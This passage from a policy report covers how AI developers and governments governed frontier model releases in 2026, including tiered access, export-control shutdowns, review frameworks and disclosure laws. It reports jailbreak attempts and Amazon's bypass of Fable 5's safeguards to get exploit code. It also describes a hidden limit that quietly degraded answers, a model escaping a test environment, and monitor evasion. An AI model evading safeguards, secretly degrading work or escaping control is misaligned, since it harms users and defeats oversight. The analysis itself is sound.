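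When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The same happens when it detects signs of distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's early data, this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biological ones. It also began keeping all business customers' exchanges with these models for 30 days to investigate attacks.

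Anthropic invited outsiders to try to break the safeguards. Participants in its bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Classifiers also offer no protection against someone who steals the model's parameters. Anthropic wrote in the system card that a highly sophisticated state attacker might well gain access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, though Anthropic did not think such attackers were prioritising this.

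Anthropic has since loosened its restrictions. In September, it let the next public version, Fable 5.1, look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 would not do. In October, it opened three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI instead began by selling its models widely and reserving some cyber functions for approved users. In December 2025, it warned that its next models might be very good at hacking and promised tiered access for qualifying customers who work on cyberdefence. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, which it did as a precaution.

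Astra was a harder case. After the August warning, OpenAI paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI began supplying it to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak.

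By September the two companies had reached nearly the same arrangement. Their policies had differed more in the spring, because Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including its ordinary programming ability. This denied customers more of the model's useful abilities, but it did not rely on filters that might fail.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs stronger safeguards, but the threshold doesn't by itself keep the model off the market. Astra reached its first customers less than four weeks after the first warning, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether the safeguards were strong enough by then.

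### The company as its own judge

The oldest objection to this arrangement is that nobody should assess a product they want to sell, and Anthropic's documents contain some evidence for it. In April, its higher biological threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes. The company admitted that, read literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably change the wording. By June, the threshold covered only models that could replace world-leading specialists, and Mythos 5 fell just short.

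The new wording is clearer, and there is a sensible reason for it, since a threshold that many ordinary models cross is useless as a warning. It is still uncomfortable that the company changed the threshold when its own model was near it and it had a product to release. An outside body without that interest might have chosen the same wording.

The timing of Fable 5's release is also awkward. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model safely, and that as far as it knew no other developer had either. A week later it released one, Fable 5, and called the safeguards robust enough. It had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that month.

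Part of the explanation is that Anthropic gave up one of its own conditions. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it launched were deliberately broad, blocking most questions about biology and chemistry along with the few dangerous ones. That is a respectable way to release a model sooner, and it inconveniences harmless users rather than endangering potential victims. But anyone outside the company has to trust that a week was long enough to determine whether the safeguards were strong enough.

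Defenders of developers can fairly reply that readers know about the changed threshold and the awkward dates because Anthropic published them. The company also admitted in April that it had found oversights late in testing, some of which could have led it to underestimate the model, and that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgement. A company that only wanted to look good would have left this out. Outsiders can use such disclosures to find weak points, but they can only press the company to fix them.

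### Choosing who benefits

Anthropic also decided who would get the head start. In its June announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 partners made up at most about one in a thousand of them.

Any early programme has to leave most people out, because wide access would include attackers. Choosing organisations by the number of people an attack on them could hurt is a defensible rule, and better than selling places to the highest bidder. But the choice had commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products, and their rivals without access had to compete against companies using a better model. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also partners, and had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They run so much of the world's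 computing that any sensible list would include them, so their selection doesn't prove favouritism, but their investments made it hard for Anthropic to show there was none. There is also a dispute over which foreign governments and companies got access.

### The limit that users could not see

The sharpest dispute was over another of Fable 5's safeguards, which the system card described at launch as a limit on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing chips or software for large training runs. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and unlike the other safeguards, this one gave users no notice. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings.

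Anthropic had therefore disclosed the limit publicly, on page 13 of a 319-page document, but hidden it from the users it affected. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz reports the company's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The effect on those users could be serious, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was bad at the task or had been deliberately made worse.

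Critics reacted immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the passage "appalling", and Dean Ball, who found it "shockingly hostile". DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* accepted the split between Fable and Mythos as reasonable but objected to limits on work that might compete with Anthropic.

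Within 48 hours Anthropic agreed to stop keeping the limit secret. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic kept the limit itself, citing its terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, and national security, since foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips.

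Another reason Anthropic had given in the system card was its fear of speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that if the worry is that AI will accelerate its own development, the company with the best model should agree not to use it to develop AI, and everyone else should have access. His proposal exposes the weak point in Anthropic's position, because Anthropic's own researchers went on using such models to build the next ones. Anthropic can answer that it takes more care than its rivals would, which may be true, but any company could make the same claim.

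A safety reason is easier to believe when the company loses something by acting on it. Anthropic lost customers by keeping Mythos Preview off general sale in April, though perhaps fewer than it seems, because by June it was so short of computing capacity that it rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans. It lost very little by limiting help to competitors in June, so the April decision is better evidence of good faith.

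### No right of appeal

Anthropic corrected the hidden limit quickly, and supporters of company discretion can fairly count that in its favour. But the correction depended on luck as well as goodwill. The company had published the limit, someone had noticed it on page 13, and the people who objected had large audiences. A small security firm that Anthropic keeps out of Glasswing has none of these advantages. It can apply again or complain in public, but no outside body can hear its case and overrule the company.

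The same goes for someone who thinks a release is too dangerous. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports, and outside testers examine its models before launch. They can tell the company it is wrong, but the company can still release the model.

Anthropic suggested in its Glasswing announcement that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. It did not suggest that such a body should decide which models to release.

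## Government review before release

A government, rather than the developer, could decide whether a model is released. The Trump administration began doing this in June 2026, when it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Officials had not yet finished writing any rules for such reviews.

### Why a government should decide

Most of the people a bad release would harm are not the developer's customers. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm would fall on patients, who have no say in Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety policy but can vote for their government. The United States already regulates many products that affect health and safety before companies can sell them. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for a similar mandatory check for frontier models.

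Engineers can estimate how likely a model's safeguards are to fail, but whether faster medical research is worth that risk depends on what people value. A company that earns money from the release is badly placed to make that judgment for everyone. In an editorial republished by Mint, The Economist argued that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and then leave the evaluation of models to experts.

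A state also knows things that a developer doesn't. Anthropic can measure how well a model breaks into computers, but it can't know which software flaws a hostile intelligence service already knows about.

A government can also force companies to comply. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and nobody outside the company could prevent that. A law would bind every developer, so one that waited for a review would not lose customers to one that skipped it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

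But governments have their own interests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has the central role in the current American system, both protects American computers and breaks into those of other countries. It therefore has a reason not to hurry the repair of a flaw it hopes to exploit. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks the review's real use is to give the government a head start in both attack and defence.

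### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), it was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified set of tests for how good AI models are at hacking. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

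- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days come before a developer gives a model to its early partners, although summaries often describe them as coming before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners in April and released a comparable model to the public two months later. If the order had been in force, the 30 days would have come before the April release to partners.

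The text leaves two large gaps. The tests concern only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so they never start for a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that some developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models together in federal systems could attract attackers.

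On paper, everything in the order is voluntary, and it explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. A president couldn't create such a requirement by executive order alone, because an order can only enforce powers that Congress has already granted. But Congress had already granted some powers that cover AI models, including control over exports.

### How a rule about foreigners shut off everyone

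Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

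The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. The Economist suspected that officials knew this and used the directive because they had no other means of intervening.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It later tested other models on the flaws from Amazon's report. It reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the government banned Fable 5 for capabilities that people could get from other models. This account comes from the company whose product had been shut off, but officials gave the public very little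 information to check it against.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". That finding makes the original order harder to justify.

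Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* connects the decision to these promises. Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not tell from these accounts whether the classifier, the promises, or both had satisfied the government.

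News reports and commentators give different lengths for the shutdown, most often 18 or 19 days. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but Fable 5's users were without it for 19 days because Anthropic did not restore public access until 1 July.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June, reported that the request came from the White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

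OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it supplied the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) to around 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). Such approval goes further than the executive order, which has developers and officials choose trusted partners together.

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It presented the limited preview as a short-term step towards wider access. The preview lasted about two weeks.

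The choice of models is hard to explain. Caution about Sol made sense because it was the strongest, and OpenAI considered it competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. But the request also covered Terra, which OpenAI described as about as good as GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. Terra may have been better at hacking than that comparison suggests, since all three versions improved strongly on another hacking test. Without a public threshold, outsiders can't tell whether officials had a reason to hold back Terra or held back every version with the same name.

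It's also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Its announcement describes a request, and the order says participation is voluntary. But the announcement came two weeks after the government forced its main rival's best models offline, and OpenAI could expect that refusing might bring the same treatment.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

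The White House previewed its review framework to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the largest developers because everyone else has to guess at the rules. The secrecy may affect smaller firms less, since Politico's sources said that the review would cover only the most capable American models. But a small firm that is catching up still needs to know when the review would start to apply.

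In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access to restricted models and found no published criteria for choosing them. She also notes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the report is accurate, the public lost a source of independent test results just as the government started to rely on such tests.

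The Semafor columnist partly defends the secrecy. He doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so he thinks there is little of substance to hide, and he expects the government to want to keep its findings about hacking secret. Protecting those findings is a good reason to classify the tests and their results, but a weaker reason to hide how long a review can last or whether a company can challenge the outcome.

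OpenAI submitted Astra for review before releasing it in September, and Altman called the process productive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The framework was apparently still unpublished in early December, when officials were setting deadlines under the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement with the companies.

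### Licensing

A licensing law would require a developer to get the government's permission before releasing a model, and perhaps before building one. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator with a three-tiered licensing system that covers models before, during and after development. The regulator would also ban certain capabilities outright, such as a model's ability to copy itself without authorisation or improve itself autonomously.

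Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for an agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that this agency would have statutory power to block unsafe models. The company later drafted a bill, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes how the bill strictly limits that power. The government could block a model only if it could foresee a disaster in the near future that would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

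Under this bill, the Commerce Department could not have shut off Fable 5 with a letter, and on the evidence Anthropic has described, it would probably have lost in court too. The bill, written by the company that received the June order, therefore protects developers well against arbitrary orders, but it may protect them too much. When a capability is new and nobody has misused it yet, officials may struggle to prove that a disaster is near.

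### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which the news outlet NOTUS linked to in a 17 November newsletter, proposes that the government, rather than each company, define what counts as dangerous. It reads like a political platform, but it is unclear who wrote it, so it is not good evidence of who supports the idea.

The proposal draws on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, each of which has its own required safeguards. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have a similar system of biosafety levels. Under the proposal, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale for AI within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. A model's level on the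 scale would determine the safeguards it needed.

Examiners posted permanently inside the companies would check that the safeguards were in place, much as federal examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants. The Pentagon also stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee the work. Companies that concealed known risks would face legal consequences.

A public scale would tell developers much more than the classified tests do, and it would cover more than hacking. But the nuclear comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody can measure a model's danger directly. Inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a building holds, and physicists know what that amount can do. A scale for models, written in advance, also can't list abilities that nobody has thought of. The examiners partly address this because they work inside a company and can notice what the scale left out.

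The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants binding federal standards, with government examiners to check that each developer follows them. In ARI's fictional example, a company notifies the government 45 days before it uses a new model internally. Examiners in the company's offices have known about the model for months, so nobody has to react in a hurry. A separate team then comes from a national laboratory to test the model. Each specialist on that team tests for the same danger at every developer, and can therefore compare companies in a way that no single company can.

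This would close the gap that the executive order leaves around internal use, but it would require many experts the government doesn't have. Resident examiners could also become too friendly with the people they watch, a familiar problem in banking. A separate testing team is a sensible protection against that.

### Objections to the current system

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calls the current arrangement a de facto licensing system. His main complaint, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, is that nobody, including the officials who grant licences, knows what a company must do to get one. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

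Ball accepts that the security concerns are serious. But he argues that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Developers also need ordinary users in order to find out which safeguards block too much. And he doubts the government can write a good standard soon. When he wrote the post in June, CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos, and senior officials had fired its new head within days of hiring him.

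He expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. That was too pessimistic, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public in July, before the framework was finished. But both releases came through private negotiation, which supports his complaint that nobody knows the requirements.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about abuse of power. It points out that the executive can pull a model from the market without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. A president could call a model dangerous when he really objects to its politics. Because people use AI to write and to find information, this could get around the constitutional protection of free speech. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a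 company that does not "cooperate".

No public evidence shows that the June order was politically motivated. It came soon after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and some people suspected a grudge until the administration made its request to OpenAI. Without published reasons to check, they could only guess at the motive, which supports Cato's argument.

De Mooy starts from the view that review before release is reasonable, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. She asks whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the system:

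| De Mooy's question | What exists now | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Classified hacking tests and a decision by the NSA's Director | Public categories of capability and a stated standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days, with no stated consequence at the end | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a defined legal power |
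| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Roughly 100 organisations, with no published criteria | Published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order gives nobody a right to enforce in court | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public hear, and when? | No duty to publish anything | Yearly statistics, a summary for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

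### What criteria, time limits and appeals would fix

Published criteria would answer Ball's main criticism and De Mooy's questions about which models are covered and who gets access. They would also make it harder for a president to invent a reason after the fact, which is part of Cato's worry.

The government can publish criteria without revealing its tests. De Mooy points to export rules for encryption, which for decades stated the key lengths that brought a product under control while the government kept its assessment methods secret. AI has no equally convenient number. An earlier federal rule set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations used in training, but developers can improve a model considerably after its main training without much more computing power. De Mooy would therefore use such a number only to decide which models need a closer look. Even clear criteria would not solve the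 problem of expertise that Ball raises, since inexperienced staff may get them wrong.

A time limit would reduce the harm from delay, but only if something happens when it expires. The order doesn't say what happens after its 30 days. Formally, a developer is free to release the model anyway, but one that did so over officials' objections would risk an export-control order like the one Anthropic received. De Mooy's default to release would make the developer's position clear. However, an understaffed agency could run out of time and a dangerous model could be released unexamined, so officials would need to be able to quickly use the legal power she keeps in reserve.

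Appeals are most relevant to Cato's objection and to De Mooy's question about wrong decisions. An appeal would help in a case like Fable 5's only if it finished in less than 18 days and went to someone the president cannot overrule, such as a judge. Another department of the same administration might not qualify.

None of these reforms would require anyone to tell the public that a review had taken place, so addressing De Mooy's last question would require a separate duty to report. The reforms would also not have helped Anthropic in June if they applied only to reviews under Executive Order 14409, because the directive against Fable 5 was an export control. The government could issue another one however fair the review process became.

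Congress could close that route. Anthropic's bill would do so by barring every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and by requiring the Commerce Department to go to a judge to suspend one. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects that to be very hard.

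## Disclosure required by law

A government can also let the developer decide whether to release a model but require it to report what it knows. California has had a law of this kind since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025.

### The case for a duty to disclose

A disclosure law doesn't require an official to certify a model as safe, so a release doesn't have to wait for an understaffed agency, and a president who dislikes a company can't block its model by withholding a permit. Regulators, insurers and academics can still read the company's account of the risk and object to it, much as METR did when it found the weak point in Anthropic's risk report.

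A legal duty also binds companies that would otherwise say nothing. Without one, a company that reports its accidents looks worse than one that hides them. A Stanford group that tracks AI companies' transparency found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents, and that transparency scores had fallen on average over the previous year (CalMatters, 2025).

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to report on whatever tests a company runs stays current longer than a law that names particular hacking tests, which might already be out of date if it was written in 2025.

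The US federal government briefly imposed a duty like this. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The reports had to cover training plans, security and safety test results. The duty applied during training, so it covered unreleased models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the states have since gone furthest in requiring disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

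### What California and New York require

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

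A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers the company's capability thresholds, its security for unreleased models and its handling of risks from internal use. The company must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.
- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.
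- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, often word for word, but is stricter in a few places. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A company needs that office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself.

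### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act contains little detail on how to do this, so the Commission approved a voluntary Code of Practice that provides it. A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a Model Report with detailed test results for each model it puts on the market.

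Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, requiring a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and imposing fines. The EU therefore combines a duty to disclose with some of the powers of a licensing authority, although companies do not need permission to release a model.

| Law | Developers covered | Unreleased models | What they report | To whom | How soon | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
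|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Yes, mainly through confidential summaries | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, critical incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Release report by release; summaries every 3 months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Framework, release reports and, from 2027, yearly anonymised incident data | $1 million per violation |
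| RAISE Act | Same size limits; model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California | As in California, plus registration | The public and the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents in 72 hours | As in California, with incident data from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Unclear | Framework, Model Report, serious incidents | The AI Office | Model Report by release; incidents in 2 to 15 days | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, where needed to deal with a risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

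The American fines are small relative to developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the best-known developers take in many times more.

The thresholds also weaken the claim that these laws bind careless companies. DeepSeek's V3.2, whose system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests, builds on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. V3.2 needed some further training, but probably not enough to reach either threshold.

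### How internal models escape

Much of the required disclosure does not apply to unreleased models. Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that only uses a model internally never has to issue a transparency report on it. The company must explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the laws do not define "extensively", so it could call months of heavy use by its researchers an experiment.

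The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to report. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. Each change looks minor, but by March the model may be able to do much more. The company does not have to tell the state until the next quarterly summary. That summary leaves out the underlying test data, and officials have no independent way to check it.

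In Europe, the rules for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market, so it is uncertain whether they apply to a purely internal one. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives a reason to think they do. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that most working internal models would be covered this way. Yet they also say that, for systems used only internally, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general framework, because the detailed Model Report depends on the model being placed on the market. If the recital has the effect they describe, the Model Report should be due as well, though nobody has tested this yet.

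### Six months of unreported hacking

Suppose a large American developer starts using a new model internally on 1 January 2027, when both state laws are in force. Some of its staff in New York and Europe use it too. On 15 February, the company's researchers discover that the model can break into well-defended networks. The company keeps using the model until the end of June but never releases it, and nobody is hurt.

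In California, the first quarterly summary would reach the Office of Emergency Services around the end of March, about six weeks after the discovery. It would include the hacking only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. Hacking counts as such a risk under the law when the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, so a company whose staff supervise every attack might reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. If the summary did describe the ability, a few officials would know by April, but the public wouldn't, because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The yearly public report would also leave out the discovery, because it covers only incidents, and finding an ability in a test doesn't count as an incident.

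New York's officials would receive the same summary at about the same time. They would already have the company's name, owners and contact details from its registration, which doesn't list internal models.

If Recital 97 brings the model under the EU rules, the AI Office in Brussels should get a detailed Model Report when internal use begins and an update after February, once the company accepts that the change is material. If the recital doesn't, the office would have only a framework that describes the company's general procedures and may not mention this model. The US federal government's review is voluntary and would give it no right to any information.

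Suppose that in April the model leaves a test environment and breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In California, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The company might therefore not have to report the break-in to California. Under the European Code, a developer may have to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it never releases the model, so European officials might learn of an American accident before California officials do.

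In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend mandatory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked how the state could require independent checks on companies' safety frameworks.

### Bills in Congress

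The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal from July 2026, would close part of the same gap. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that reports would cover internal use and that state attorneys general could choose to receive them. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a non-lawyer, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. It takes this to mean that a company would have 72 hours to report any model that breaks out of its test environment.

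Congress had not passed this bill by early December 2026. Nor had it passed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a separate federal proposal.

### What a report on internal models should contain

The existing laws require companies to summarise the risks of internal use but largely let them decide what to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions. It focuses on models that do privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use them too.

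**Capabilities.** A company would say how its internal models are related to its public ones, where their abilities differ sharply, and how the internal models score on tests of AI research skills. It would also report what share of its internal computing goes to these models. Outsiders could then spot a jump in ability and estimate how fast the company is automating its research. But rivals would learn about a new model long before its release, and a visible shift of computing power towards internal research might push them to shift theirs too. To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, and giving rounded figures for computing power.

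**Usage.** These questions cover what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and how many of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews. The answers indicate how far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed. They might also reveal the company's methods, or embarrass it if hardly anyone checks the models' work. The company can protect its methods by answering in general terms. Charnock and colleagues admit that nothing fully removes the risk of embarrassment, since a regulator may object to what it reads.

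**Safety mitigations.** The company would describe how it monitors its models, whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and how the models score on tests for deception. Outside experts can use such information to find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of a monitoring system helps an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish the general methods used to shape a model's behaviour and share the specific safeguards only through secure channels.

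Governance disclosures cover who can use the models, which uses the company forbids, and what staff do when a model behaves badly. They would show whether a handful of people control a very powerful system. A company might avoid examining itself closely because it would have to publish what it finds. It might also point to a rival with weaker rules and decide that its own are good enough. Keeping some reviews confidential would reduce the first risk, but it would also hide their findings from the public.

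Companies may object to answering all of this, so Charnock and colleagues pick four questions to start with: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and how much of its training process humans review. They want a report after every significant change and at least every 90 days.

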